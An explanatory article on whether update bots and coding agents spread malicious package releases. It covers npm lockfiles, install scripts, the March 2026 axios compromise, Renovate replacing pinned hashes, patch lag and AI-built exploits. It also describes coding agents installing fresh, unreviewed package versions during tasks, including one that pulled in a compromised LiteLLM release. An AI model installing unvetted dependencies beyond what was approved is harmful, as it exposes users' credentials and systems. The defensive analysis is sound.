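# Do coding agents that update dependencies spread software supply chain attacks?

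## How software updates work and where an attacker can enter

Programmers build most software from packages, units of reusable code that other people write and publish, usually for free. The packages a project uses are its dependencies. A project uses some packages directly, and those bring in many more through their own dependencies. Programmers download packages from registries, public services such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. In a software supply chain attack, an attacker puts harmful code into a package, and projects that depend on the package download the code onto their machines.

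Packages change often and updating them is tedious, so programmers have automated much of the work. Update bots such as Dependabot and Renovate are rule-based programs that look for newer versions and propose them. More recently, programmers have also given some of this work to coding agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools, editing files, running commands and installing packages until they finish a task. Whether either kind of automation helps attackers depends on how a new version gets from the registry into a running program, and on who reviews it along the way.

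### One update, step by step

Two people maintain a hypothetical booking website in JavaScript. It formats dates with a package from npm, currently at version 5.6.0. The site's manifest, a file that lists its direct dependencies, gives a range of acceptable versions for each one. The usual form, ^5.6.0, allows 5.7.0 or 5.8.1 but not 6.0.0, because by convention a change in the first number signals incompatibility. With ranges, the maintainers don't have to edit the manifest for every small fix, but they also approve releases that nobody has written yet. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that most version constraints in manifests are ranges like this, and notes that ranges also let a harmful release spread quickly.

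When someone first installs the site's dependencies, npm picks a specific version of each package from the allowed range and records its choices in a lockfile. According to npm's documentation page *package-lock.json*, this file lists the exact version of every package in the dependency tree, where it came from and a cryptographic hash of its contents. The maintainers store the lockfile with their code so that colleagues and test servers get identical packages. As long as the recorded versions fit the manifest, npm installs them and ignores anything newer. For automated environments, npm offers a stricter command that stops with an error if the manifest and lockfile disagree, and never changes either.

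So if an attacker publishes a poisoned 5.7.0 of the dates package tonight, tomorrow's build of the booking site won't install it unless something changes the lockfile first, such as a deliberate update or a new package that needs the newer version. But npm uses only the top-level project's lockfile and ignores those of its dependencies, so when someone installs a published tool from scratch, npm chooses versions again from all of the tool's allowed ranges. And when someone installs a package by name alone, npm normally installs the version the registry labels "latest", which may be only a few minutes old.

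If one of the maintainers does ask for the update, npm downloads 5.7.0 and unpacks it. The package may contain an install script, which is code that runs on the user's machine during installation. These scripts are meant to compile parts of a package for a particular computer. But according to npm's *scripts*, a script can be any executable file, and it runs with the privileges of whoever runs the install. GitHub, which owns npm and makes Dependabot, says attackers favour install scripts because they can steal credentials immediately, before anybody uses the package. For years npm ran these scripts automatically. Version 12 changed this in July 2026, and a dependency's script now runs only if the project has explicitly allowed it, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). Projects on older versions of npm do not get the new default.

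Blocking install scripts prevents a package from running them during installation, but the package's ordinary code still runs as soon as an application loads it. In September 2025, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, an attacker phished one npm maintainer and published altered versions of chalk, debug and around a dozen other packages. The harmful code rewrote cryptocurrency wallet addresses inside web applications that loaded it, which does not require an install script.

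The update then becomes a pull request, a proposed change that the maintainers can inspect before they merge it into the project. In many projects, opening a pull request starts automated tests on a server. The server installs the dependencies and tests the site, so it runs version 5.7.0 before either maintainer has approved anything.

When someone does review an update, they see only a new version number in the manifest and some changed lines in the lockfile. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates* advises users to check that the tests pass, review the changelog and release notes, and merge. These steps don't include reading the package's new code, and whoever controls the package writes its release notes. Some projects skip this review and use auto-merge, which accepts pull requests by rule without a person's approval. An attentive reviewer can still keep a bad version from reaching the site's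 customers, but the review comes too late to protect the test server or the laptop on which the maintainer first tried the update.

An attacker usually publishes a release like 5.7.0 after a maintainer takeover, which means gaining the power to publish someone else's package through theft, deception or patiently earned trust. GitHub describes a recurring pattern in which an attacker compromises one maintainer's account or one project's build process, collects the credentials stored there, and uses them to publish releases of other packages. Registries have responded with trusted publishing, which replaces a maintainer's stored credentials with a registered build process, and with provenance, a signed record of which source code and build process produced a release.

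### Vulnerable versions and malicious releases

Now suppose that nobody has attacked the dates package, but a researcher finds that version 5.6.0 crashes the server when a visitor types a malformed date. The package's maintainers fix the mistake in 5.6.1 and announce it. From then on 5.6.0 is a known-vulnerable version, meaning an ordinary version with an accidental flaw that is public. Users can remove the flaw by updating, and waiting is risky because attackers can read the announcement too.

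A malicious release is a version that someone published to do harm. The old version is the safe one, and the update itself delivers the attack. A project that has installed the malicious release must return to an earlier version or move to a newer, clean one. Even that may not be enough, because the attacker still has any passwords the package already copied.

To the booking site's maintainers, the two look much the same, since each is a higher version number with notes attached. Dependabot distinguishes them only indirectly. It makes "security updates" to dependencies with known vulnerabilities and "version updates" to keep dependencies current. By default, GitHub requires a new version to have been public for three days before a version update can use it, but applies no such cooldown to security updates.

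A version is stale if it is older than the latest stable release, whether or not it has a known flaw. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) treats staleness as a security risk in itself because the latest release already contains fixes that older ones lack. This is usually a sensible rule of thumb, but when the latest release is malicious, projects that still use an older version avoid the attack.

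### What a person, a bot and an agent each decide

| Decision | Person | Update bot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which package to use | Yes | No | Often, without being asked |
| Which version | Yes, or leaves it to npm | The newest that its rules permit | Yes, from memory or by looking it up |
| Running the install | Yes | As far as it needs to prepare the change | Yes, in the middle of a task |
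| Changing the project's own code to fit | Yes | No | Yes |
| Merging | Yes | Only where the owners have set up auto-merge | Depends on the credentials it holds |

A bot has little discretion. It compares the manifest with the registry on a schedule and opens a pull request when it finds a newer version. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation* (2026) describes how an agent can take over when that isn't enough. Dependabot raises the version number, and if the new version breaks the project, the owners can assign an agent such as Copilot, Claude or Codex, which proposes code changes in a draft pull request and tries to repair any tests that the update broke. GitHub warns that these fixes may be incomplete or introduce new problems. An agent that repairs a broken test also removes a delay, because the failure used to hold the update back until a person had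 time to look at it.

Agents also add dependencies while they write new features. A bot sees a dependency only after a developer has pushed it to the shared repository, as Sharma and colleagues point out, but an agent writes it into the manifest and immediately builds and runs code that uses it. Their experiment shows that an agent's choice of version depends heavily on the tools available. They gave two agents tasks that called for a feature without mentioning any package. One agent was Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code, and the other was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash running in a similar program, OpenCode. In the 17 npm runs where an agent declared the expected dependency unaided, it never chose a stale version, because the agents used npm commands that look up the latest release. No such command exists for GitHub Actions, which are reusable steps for automated builds, so the agents wrote version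 tags from memory, and the tags were stale in all 60 runs. The same agent can therefore take both risks, installing an npm release that is minutes old and using a GitHub Action that is years behind on fixes.

Update tools of the same kind can have different permissions. The hosted version of Renovate can write to a project's code, pull requests and workflow files (the instructions for automated builds and tests), according to Renovate's *Security and Permissions*. When a company runs Renovate on its own machines, the update process has the same access as the account it runs under. GitHub's *Troubleshooting failures when Dependabot triggers existing workflows* explains that tests started by Dependabot's pull requests run as if the requests came from an outsider's copy of the project, with read-only access and none of the project's ordinary secrets. Because these limits break some workflows,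 the page also explains how owners can loosen them.

GitHub's hosted agent, Copilot cloud agent, can push to only one branch and cannot approve or merge its own pull requests. GitHub says that, by default, the project's workflows do not start until a person with write access has reviewed the code and allowed them to run. The service also checks newly added dependencies against a database of malware notices, but this helps only after someone has reported the malicious release. By the time a person sees the pull request, the agent may already have installed packages, through a process that GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment* describes as trial and error, and run builds and tests with them. Third-party code can therefore run before anyone approves the change. GitHub's *Customize the firewall* notes that the default firewall settings allow dependency downloads,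 but the agent works on a temporary machine, where there should be less for malicious code to steal.

A developer's laptop may have no such enclosure. Gumbley and Ryan observe in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* that developers work with elevated privileges, and that an assistant running commands and installing dependencies there can become a route into production systems. The traditional safeguard is to ask the user for permission. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally did this before every file change and command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On most plans, Claude Code now makes these decisions automatically by default, with safeguards that check actions before they run. One reason Anthropic gives in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* is that users approved 97% of the prompts. This figure suggests that prompts rarely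 stop an action, but it doesn't show that users approve dangerous ones, since Anthropic concedes that most of the prompts probably concerned safe commands.

### What would count as amplification

Amplification means that a compromised release reaches more projects, sooner, with less review or more access than it otherwise would. Most of the difficulty is in establishing what would have happened otherwise. An incident report in which a bot merged a malicious release proves that this can happen, but not that the bot made matters worse, because a person running an install command that afternoon might have fetched the same version.

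To measure how far a bad version spread, researchers would count the projects whose lockfiles recorded it, group them by whether a person, a bot or an agent made the change, and compare them with similar projects that update by hand. Download totals are a poor substitute because one busy test server can fetch the same package hundreds of times.

Speed is easier to measure, because registries and repositories both keep timestamps. The delay between publication and first installation matters relative to how long the release stays available. The altered chalk and debug packages were live for roughly two hours. GitHub calls that more than enough time for an update tool to open a pull request, but the tool has to check during those two hours. Daily checks are the most common setting in Dependabot configurations, at 56.2% of declared schedules in a 2023 study that Tanaka and colleagues cite. A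 bot that checks once a day, at an arbitrary hour and with no cooldown, has about a one in twelve chance of checking during a two-hour window. Across many thousands of projects, that is still a large number of pull requests, and each may start a test run.

The obvious measure of review is the share of updates that no person approved. The same 2023 study put third-party auto-merge at 8.17% of Dependabot's pull requests. That figure doesn't account for cursory approvals or for code that ran before approval, so a fuller test would also cover what the reviewer could see and what had already run. Evidence on access has to come mostly from post-mortems that establish where the code ran and which credentials it could access. A malicious release on a read-only test server counts as much towards reach as one on an administrator's laptop, though the damage may differ enormously.

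People who agree on these mechanics still disagree about the remedy. Some hold that automated updating spreads malicious releases because it leaves less time for anyone to notice them. Others reply that unpatched flaws are the greater danger, and that anything that slows updates will do more harm than it prevents. A third group sees the weakness in maintainers' accounts and registries, where the harmful version first appears and where one fix would protect every downstream project, however it updates.

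## The view that automated updating spreads malicious releases

People who blame automated updating for spreading malicious releases point mostly to timing. The altered chalk and debug packages were on npm for two hours. A project with a daily bot and auto-merge could have adopted them before anyone raised an alarm, while one updated by hand every few months would almost certainly have missed them. Tanaka and colleagues write that frequent checks and automatic merging may leave the community less time to spot a malicious package before projects adopt it. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked passwords and keys, goes further and argues that update bots now do much of the distribution for attackers.

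The best evidence for this view is the compromise of axios, a JavaScript library that programs use to send web requests. Microsoft (2026) puts axios downloads at more than 70 million a week, and Datadog's *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) counts 174,000 npm packages that depend on it.

### The axios compromise of 31 March 2026

About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company contacted Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of axios. Solar Designer (2026), in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, reproduces Saayman's account of what followed. The impostor invited Saayman to a Slack workspace with the company's branding, channels full of LinkedIn posts, and profiles of apparent employees and other open-source maintainers. The impostor then arranged a Microsoft Teams video meeting, which several people seemed to attend. During the meeting,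 Saayman saw a message that something on the computer was out of date, assumed it had to do with Teams, and installed the missing item. It was a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control the machine, and the attacker used it to obtain Saayman's npm credentials. The software developer Willison (2026), in *The Axios supply chain attack used individually targeted social engineering*, calls this "a very effective scam" and admits to clicking yes to such prompts to avoid joining meetings late.

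At 00:21 UTC on 31 March, the attacker published axios 1.14.1 from Saayman's account. Version 0.30.4 followed at about 01:00, for projects that still use the older 0.x series. According to Microsoft, which attributes the attack to a North Korean state group, the attacker left axios's own code unchanged and only added a dependency whose install script downloaded a trojan. Applications could therefore keep working normally, so a bot that merges any update that passes the tests could merge this one. The attacker also labelled 1.14.1 as the latest version, so anyone who installed axios without specifying a version received it. Projects without a lockfile also received it if their manifest allowed ^1.14.0.

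Users reported the compromise on the project's GitHub page, but the attacker also controlled Saayman's account there and deleted the reports. A second maintainer, DigitalBrainJS, had too few permissions to lock the attacker out, so contacted npm directly. Sources differ slightly on when the danger ended. In Saayman's timeline, npm removed both versions at 03:15, after 174 minutes. Datadog puts their removal at about 03:40 but counts the attack as over at 03:25, after 184 minutes, when npm replaced the harmful dependency with a placeholder. An official US alert, CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026), confirms the two versions and advises organisations to install only releases that are at least seven days old.

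Huntress, a company that monitors its customers' computers for attacks, saw a Mac run the trojan 89 seconds after publication, and at least 135 machines contacted the attacker's server during the window. Huntress considers this speed consistent with automated builds and developers' machines that use version ranges without a lockfile. eSentire, a similar company, found 19 affected customers, with the earliest case at 00:25 and most infections in the first hour. It attributes the pattern to the start of the working day and automated builds in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The window ran from 02:21 to 05:25 in Berlin, so overnight builds fit the times better than the start of the working day.

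Nineteen is also a small number for eSentire, which protects more than 2,000 organisations. The company calls the overall impact relatively small for such a popular package, and attributes this to detection on customers' machines and the quick public alarm. Researchers at the security company Elastic had raised that alarm by 01:46.

### What the bots did

On the day of the attack, Michael Straßberger (2026) warned a security mailing list that projects with automatic updates may have run the malicious code on their build servers. Straßberger found one likely example, the login server Authelia, and guessed that there were more. GitGuardian later searched public repositories for changes that updated axios to a malicious version.

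| GitGuardian's count | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Moved to a malicious axios version | at least 895 |
| Still available at the time of analysis | 527 |
| Of these 527: changed by a direct push | 313 |
| Of these 527: changed through a pull request | 214 |
| Of these 214: pull request opened by a bot | 154 (Dependabot 111, Renovate 30) |
| Of these 154: merged | 95 |
| Of these 95: merged by a bot | 50 |

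Dependabot made the earliest change, five minutes after the malicious release was published. Bots opened 72% of the pull requests, or 29% of all the changes that GitGuardian could still examine. In 50 projects a bot also did the merging, so the release entered the main code without any person's approval. People probably made the other 45 merges, in which case those projects had a human reviewer who did not stop the release. GitGuardian thinks developers approve such pull requests without much scrutiny because they are routine. The 59 bot pull requests that nobody merged could also have done harm if their test runs installed the new version.

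GitGuardian's example of an unattended merge is generator-jhipster, a tool that generates web applications. Dependabot opened a pull request 40 minutes after the release, and the project's auto-merge rule merged it 16 minutes later. The rule covered all Dependabot updates except those that changed the first number in the version, so it covered the update to 1.14.1.

However, a notice that GitHub sent to the JHipster developers lists affected workflow runs in generator-jhipster from 00:27 UTC that night, about half an hour before Dependabot opened its pull request. If axios was the cause, as the timing suggests, the project's builds had already fetched the malicious release by another route.

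Bots plainly carried the release into many projects, but the main difficulty with GitGuardian's count is that some of those projects might have installed it anyway. GitGuardian also gives no figure for the projects that use axios and did not update during the window, with or without a bot. The 154 pull requests would be alarming if 300 projects had bots ready to update axios that night, but if 30,000 did, nearly all of them escaped. The largest group in the count is 313 direct changes, and GitGuardian did not identify whether agents or people made them. Coding agents may have made some, since they can commit under a developer's own account. GitGuardian saw only public repositories, and 368 of the 895 had become unavailable before it could analyse them.

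An automated build can also expose valuable credentials to a malicious release. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) describes how a workflow used in signing its Mac applications, including the ChatGPT desktop app, downloaded and ran axios 1.14.1. The workflow had access to the certificate that identifies OpenAI's software as genuine. OpenAI concluded that the attacker probably did not obtain the certificate and found no evidence of misuse, but it replaced the certificate anyway and asked all its Mac users to update. It traced the incident to a workflow that referred to a component by a movable label instead of an exact version and set no minimum age for new packages. The account mentions no update bot, but a build that chooses its versions afresh on every run is also a form of automated updating. Microsoft (2026) gave users of its build service, Azure Pipelines,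 a similar warning about builds that had chosen their versions while the malicious release was available.

### When a bot replaces a pinned version

Developers usually avoid surprise updates by pinning a dependency, which means naming one exact version. For GitHub Actions, the strictest pin is a commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the code. A version label is weaker because the action's owner, or an attacker with the owner's access, can move it to different code.

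Earlier in March 2026, attackers compromised trivy-action, a GitHub Action that runs the vulnerability scanner Trivy. GitGuardian found a few projects that had pinned the action to a hash but still ran the malicious code, because Renovate replaced the hash with a new one under the same version label. In most of these cases, the change triggered the workflow that used the action, so the project ran the malicious code while still testing whether to accept the change.

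The code's access depended on which event started the workflow. The safer event gave it read-only access and none of the project's secrets, which is still enough to steal the source code of a private project. The riskier event let it read every secret stored for the builds.

These cases are too few to estimate how common this is, but they are better evidence of amplification than the axios count, because it is clear what would have happened without the bot. A pinned hash does not change by itself, so these projects would have kept running the old, clean code until someone edited the workflow by hand.

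### How quickly projects accept updates

The fullest figures on update habits are now several years old. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022; final version 2023) covers 1,823 popular and active GitHub projects up to February 2022. Tanaka and colleagues cite its figures for daily checks (56.2%) and third-party auto-merge (8.17%). Projects had to use third-party tools because GitHub had refused to build auto-merge into Dependabot. GitHub's reason, given years before the axios incident, was that malicious dependencies could then spread without maintainers' supervision.

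Dependabot made projects more current. Across 613 npm projects, dependencies were on average 49 days behind the latest release when the project adopted Dependabot, and 25 days behind three months later. By then more than a third of the projects had no lag. This also means that more projects run the newest release on any given day, including when that release is malicious.

He and colleagues found that projects merged about 70% of Dependabot's ordinary pull requests, with a median delay of about four hours. Of the developers they surveyed, 85% agreed that they respond fast when an update can be safely merged. The malicious axios versions were available for less than four hours, so at that pace at least half of merges would have come after npm removed them. Auto-merge can act within minutes, which may be why bots made more than half of the merges in GitGuardian's axios count, compared with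 roughly one in nine in the older data. The samples differ, and auto-merge may simply have become more common since 2022. Still, a short-lived malicious release would probably do most of its damage in projects that merge updates without waiting for a person.

Both sets of figures also predate Dependabot's current default waiting period of three days. Tanaka and colleagues note that, until at least the end of April 2026, Dependabot applied no waiting period unless a project had set one.

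### How often a project chooses new versions

The timing argument applies to ordinary installs as well as to bots. Suppose a machine installs axios afresh once a day at a random time, with no lockfile or cooldown and a version range that admits the malicious release. If that release stays up for 184 of the day's 1,440 minutes, the machine has a 184/1,440, or about 13%, chance of installing it. If the machine instead installs axios eight times a day at even intervals, the installs are 180 minutes apart, so at least one must fall within the 184-minute window.

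| Fresh installs per day | Chance of meeting the release, evenly spaced | Chance, at independent random times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 13% |
| 4 | 51% | 42% |
| 8 | 100% | 67% |
| 24 | 100% | 96% |

The right-hand column is 1 − (1 − 184/1,440)ⁿ, where n is the number of installs. Eight evenly spaced installs are no longer certain to encounter the release if the window is slightly shorter. With Saayman's removal time, the window shrinks to 174 minutes and the chance falls to 97%.

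The result depends more on the assumptions than on the arithmetic. The risk is zero as long as a lockfile stays unchanged or a cooldown is longer than the window. But some machines have no such protection and install on a schedule. GitHub's notice to the JHipster developers also lists a run at 02:53 UTC on the night of the attack, in a repository for daily builds. It looks like a routine job that happened to run during the three hours.

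People who hold this view expect coding agents to increase the number of fresh installs, because an agent may start each task on a clean machine and can work overnight or in parallel with other agents. GitGuardian points out that an agent may write code for almost any task. It may also use a different installation tool from the one the company has secured, or fetch packages from a public registry when the company normally uses a private copy. Some of this happens in experiments that security teams do not track. GitGuardian helped investigate one such case, in which an agent updated an experiment's lockfile and installed a compromised release of LiteLLM, a Python package.

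Beyond that case, the expectation is an inference. GitGuardian did not measure how often agents install packages, and extra installs add no risk of this kind if they come from an existing lockfile that the agent leaves unchanged. The risk depends on how often agents choose new versions. In the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, agents looked up npm's latest release when they added a package, which suggests that they could choose a new version whenever they need a new package.

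The day after the axios attack, Microsoft, which owns GitHub, advised customers to replace version ranges with exact versions and upgrade by hand, and to disable or restrict bots such as Dependabot and Renovate for critical packages. It also warned that exact versions stay the same until someone changes them manually. Security fixes therefore also have to be installed by hand.

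## The view that unpatched flaws are the greater danger

People who defend automated updating argue that restricting update bots, as Microsoft advised after the axios attack, guards against a rare event but worsens the common problem of fixes never being installed. Most organisations already run old code with published flaws, and AI has made it much quicker to turn a published fix into a working attack. The Eclipse Foundation's *Frontier AI and the next phase of software vulnerability defence* (2026) urges Europe to treat the rapid deployment of patches as critical infrastructure.

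Locati (2026) attributes slow patching to the way companies approve changes. Someone identifies a flaw and opens a ticket, which joins a queue, goes through a prioritisation meeting and a change board, and then waits for a maintenance window. Companies designed these steps to avoid breaking working systems, but even an important fix can take weeks or months to get through them.

### How far behind projects are

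The most detailed recent figures come from Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* (2026), which covers tens of thousands of applications. In January 2026 the median dependency was 278 days behind its latest major version, up from 215 days a year earlier. For Java, the median was 492 days. Datadog sells tools that find vulnerable dependencies and took these figures from its own products, so they describe companies that already pay some attention to the problem.

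Many versions that are 278 days old have a known flaw, though not all do. Datadog found at least one exploitable vulnerability in 87% of organisations and in 40% of all services. It used public catalogues of exploits and of flaws that attackers have used, so "exploitable" means that someone has shown how to attack the flaw, not that an attacker could reach it in that particular service. Older libraries also had more known flaws. Those published in 2023 had an average of 3.8 per service, compared with 1.3 for those published in 2025, although Datadog attributes much of the 2023 figure to six flaws in Spring, a popular set of Java libraries.

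Sharma and colleagues cite earlier research in which systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues as up-to-date ones. Teams that neglect updates may neglect other things too, so updating alone might not remove the whole difference.

A fix also has to reach the running program. If the maintainers of the booking website merge a fix but publish the site only once a month, their customers may use the flawed version for weeks. In Datadog's data, dependencies were a median of 172 days behind in services deployed daily and 295 days behind in those deployed less than once a month. An update bot cannot shorten the delay between merging and publishing unless the project also deploys automatically.

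### From a published fix to a working attack

Attackers can use a security fix to find the flaw it corrects. In open-source software, anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what an attacker could have done before the change. This used to take an experienced person days. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how the security analyst Himanshu Anand used a language model to do this in half an hour, after several security patches for React, a widely used web framework. Anand now advises administrators to install patches immediately instead of waiting for a monthly maintenance window.

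Attackers have become faster too. *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook*, by the news outlet Axios (unrelated to the JavaScript library), quotes Hido Cohen of the security firm Dream, whose team saw an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed and aim it at government customers. The same article cites Verizon's finding that companies took a median of 43 days to patch critical bugs in 2025, up from 32 the year before. Cohen's example is a single case and Verizon's figure is not specific to packages, but the gap is large enough that even rough figures suggest attackers can exploit a flaw well before most companies patch it.

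WordPress, which Searchlight Cyber estimates runs more than 500 million websites, is a clear recent example of automatic updating as a defence. In July 2026 a Searchlight researcher used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to audit its code. According to Pixee (2026), a company that sells automated fixes, after about ten hours and $25 of computing the model had found a way to take over a site without logging in. WordPress released emergency fixes on 17 July and forced them onto sites automatically. Another security company reproduced one of the flaws within minutes of its disclosure, so attackers could have exploited it before site owners had time to read a notice and install the fix themselves. However, an attacker who gained control of WordPress's update service could use it to deliver a malicious release just as widely.

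In some of the most alarming cases, though, faster updating would not have helped, because no fix had been released yet. Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, publicly proposed a fix for a flaw in cohttp, a web library for the OCaml language. According to Madhavapeddy, quoted in Willison (2026), probes for that kind of flaw reached Madhavapeddy's own website within about ten minutes. Such a fix normally takes a few days to discuss, and Madhavapeddy considers a release within a week or two reasonable. Nesbitt (2026) reports in *this week in package management* that an agent given only a loose description of the flaw wrote a working attack in less than a minute. Automated scanners constantly probe websites for common flaws, so the timing of the probes may be partly coincidence, but the agent's result doesn't depend on that timing.

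Something similar happened with Linux in May. Hyunwoo Kim found a serious flaw and followed the usual procedure of fixing the code quietly in public and telling only a closed list of security engineers why the fix mattered. jefftk (2026) writes in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* that an outsider noticed the change, understood it and published the flaw. The Decoder reports instead that third parties had found the same kind of flaw independently. Either way, the planned five days of secrecy ended within hours, before any Linux distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

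Maintainers can also fix a flaw in a project's main code and never add the fix to the released versions that people use. Roi Nisimi, whom Bressers (2026) interviewed in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, searches for these missing fixes and calls them "backport gaps". A bot that compares version numbers would report such a project as up to date.

Dan Lorenc of Chainguard, which sells software with known flaws already removed, argues in Bronsdon's *Time to Exploit is Negative* (2026) that patching speed now decides whether attackers or defenders win. Lorenc points out that the average time to exploit has become negative, meaning that attackers on average strike before a flaw is officially disclosed or fixed. This only partly supports the conclusion, because when an attack begins before a fix exists, even an instant update comes too late for the first victims. Fast patching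 protects only those whom attackers have not yet reached when the fix appears.

### Whether update bots get fixes installed

Researchers have studied update bots for almost a decade. Tanaka and colleagues summarise much of this work, most of which predates coding agents. Mirhosseini and Parnin (2017) found that projects that received automated pull requests updated their dependencies 1.6 times as often as projects that used no notification tools. Yet developers merged only about a third of the pull requests. The developers Mirhosseini and Parnin surveyed worried mainly that an update would break something, that its consequences would be hard to understand, and that adapting the code would take too much work.

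The 1.6 figure may overstate the bots' effect, because developers who install an update tool probably already care more about updates. He and colleagues partly avoid this problem by measuring the lag in the same npm projects before and after each adopted Dependabot. They found that the lag roughly halved. But a team might turn on the bot as part of a general clean-up, which could also reduce the lag.

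Developers did not always adopt security fixes more readily than ordinary updates. Alfadel and colleagues (2021) found that Dependabot's security pull requests helped developers deal with known flaws, but that a significant portion remained unmerged. Kula and colleagues (2018) had already found that many developers did not know about security advisories or were reluctant to update despite them. Chinthanet and colleagues (2021) found significant delays in npm before a package's maintainers released a fix, before its direct users adopted it, and before it reached projects further along the chain. A bot in the last project can shorten only the delay in that project's own update.

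Bots also create work for maintainers. Rombaut and colleagues (2023) studied Greenkeeper, an older bot for npm, and found that a large share of its notifications took up maintainers' attention without a corresponding benefit. A developer who has closed many pointless pull requests may well close the next one without noticing that it fixes a serious flaw.

This burden is growing as AI finds more flaws. By late July 2026, the US national database had recorded more than 45,000 vulnerabilities for the year, nearly as many as in all of 2025, according to Business Report's *AI is uncovering software security flaws at a record pace* (2026). Michael Duffy, the acting chief information security officer of the US government, told a conference that the backlog of unfixed flaws had never been larger, E&E News reported in *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws* (2026). If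 a team receives twice as many updates and has no more time for them, it must either leave more of them waiting, which exposes it to known flaws, or check each one less closely, which makes a malicious release easier to miss.

Many projects have never set up regular updates. When Tanaka and colleagues checked 9,165 of the most popular repositories on GitHub in May 2026, only 1,529, or about one in six, had a Dependabot configuration file. Some of the rest use Renovate, and owners can turn on Dependabot's security updates without such a file, so the share with some kind of update bot is higher. But less popular projects are probably less likely to have one.

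### What a coding agent adds

A coding agent could help with all the worries that developers reported in 2017. Suppose the booking website's dates package fixes its crash only in version 6.0.0, which also renames a function that the site calls in thirty places. Dependabot can raise the version number, but the tests then fail and the pull request waits until a developer has time to update the calls. An agent can read the error messages and the package's release notes, update the thirty calls and run the tests again. If a test still fails, it can look for the cause and try another fix.

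Even small updates can need this kind of repair. Tanaka and colleagues cite two studies of Java packages that found minor releases and patches sometimes contain incompatible changes, although the version number is supposed to indicate such changes. Developers therefore have some reason to distrust any update, including one described only as a bug fix.

Findley (2026), writing for the software company Neomind Labs, argues that AI is making it cheap to do the tedious work that led companies to put off patches until the next quarter. People would still decide which problems matter, review the agent's changes and try the result on a test copy of the site. Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) likewise say in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, a guide for open-source projects, that language models can write patches and review code faster than any human team, but they also call this a growing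 operational challenge for maintainers.

GitHub already lets owners hand such repairs to agents, but warns that the fixes may be incomplete. The main weakness of the method is that tests check only what somebody thought to test. If no test covers bookings that run past midnight, an agent can adapt the site to the new dates package, pass every test and still move some customers' bookings by a day. Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy, recommends combining AI with fixed rules and human judgement so that agents do not cause unpredictable failures in deployment.

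Agents do not always choose to repair flaws, either. In the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, both agents sometimes deliberately chose an older version for compatibility, as a cautious developer might.

Repair also changes what the reviewer sees. After an agent has adapted the project, the pull request may contain dozens of changes to the project's own code, which a careful reviewer will want to read. But it still doesn't show the new code inside the package, which is where any malicious code would be.

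Still, this ability probably helps defenders more than attackers. Applications kept working with the malicious axios release, so nobody needed to repair anything. Attackers generally want their release to install smoothly. The updates that get stuck for months are more often legitimate ones that change how a package works. If agents get those installed, they reduce the number of known flaws in use and do little to help the next attack like the one on axios. The danger from agents comes more from how often they install new versions and what they can access when they do.

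### Weighing a flaw against a malicious release

Datadog's 87% is not directly comparable with another figure in the same research, which found that 1.6% of organisations using npm used at least one known malicious package version during 2025. A flaw does no harm until an attacker finds the program, reaches the flawed part and exploits it, and for most flaws in most services this never happens. A malicious release can act as soon as someone installs or builds with it. In August 2026, for example, an attacker used a stolen account to publish malicious versions of several Rust packages, with a script that fetched more code from the attacker during the build. The registry removed them in under two hours, according to Nesbitt, but anyone who had built a project with them in that time may have run the attacker's code.

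Datadog also tried to estimate how many serious flaws matter in practice. It took flaws officially rated "critical" and lowered the rating if the service was not in production, attackers could not reach it from the internet, no public exploit existed, or the forecast chance of exploitation was below 1%. Only 18% were still critical, ranging from 2% for .NET to 49% for PHP. A team that rushed to install every critical fix would therefore spend most of its effort on flaws that posed little immediate danger.

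That estimate could be too reassuring. It dates from January 2026, and the forecast relies on what attackers exploited in the past, when writing an exploit took more skill. If an agent can now write one in minutes, attackers may start to use flaws that were not worth the trouble before. The adjustment also doesn't account for whether a program calls the flawed code, which could make the estimate too high or too low. In a study that Nesbitt summarises, Zhang and colleagues found that 34% of 972 Java modules directly used packages they had never declared, which had come in through other dependencies. In that sample, 36 published flaws were in functions that the projects called directly, and the developers may not have known that they relied on the packages concerned.

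The two dangers also have different timescales. If a fix is released the day a flaw is disclosed, and attackers need nine hours to build an exploit, as in Cohen's case, or half an hour, as in Anand's experiment, a project is open to attack for the following periods.

| Fix installed after | Open to attack if the exploit takes 9 hours | Open to attack if it takes 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 42 days 15 hours | 42 days 23.5 hours |
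| 7 days | 6 days 15 hours | 6 days 23.5 hours |
| 1 day | 15 hours | 23.5 hours |
| 4 hours | none | 3.5 hours |

Patching in one day instead of 43 removes about 98% of the exposure in either case. Patching in four hours instead of one day removes at most 20 hours more. Patching even faster brings a new danger, since the malicious axios versions were available for about three hours after publication. On these numbers, the case for automation is very strong for a company that patches every six weeks and much weaker for one that patches every day.

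The table counts every hour of exposure as equally dangerous, which may be wrong. If automated attackers try every vulnerable site on the first day, a project that updates the next day is hardly better off than one that takes six weeks. Madhavapeddy's ten-minute figure suggests that this can happen with flaws that are easy to reach over the internet. It seems much less likely for a package that only formats dates inside a private application.

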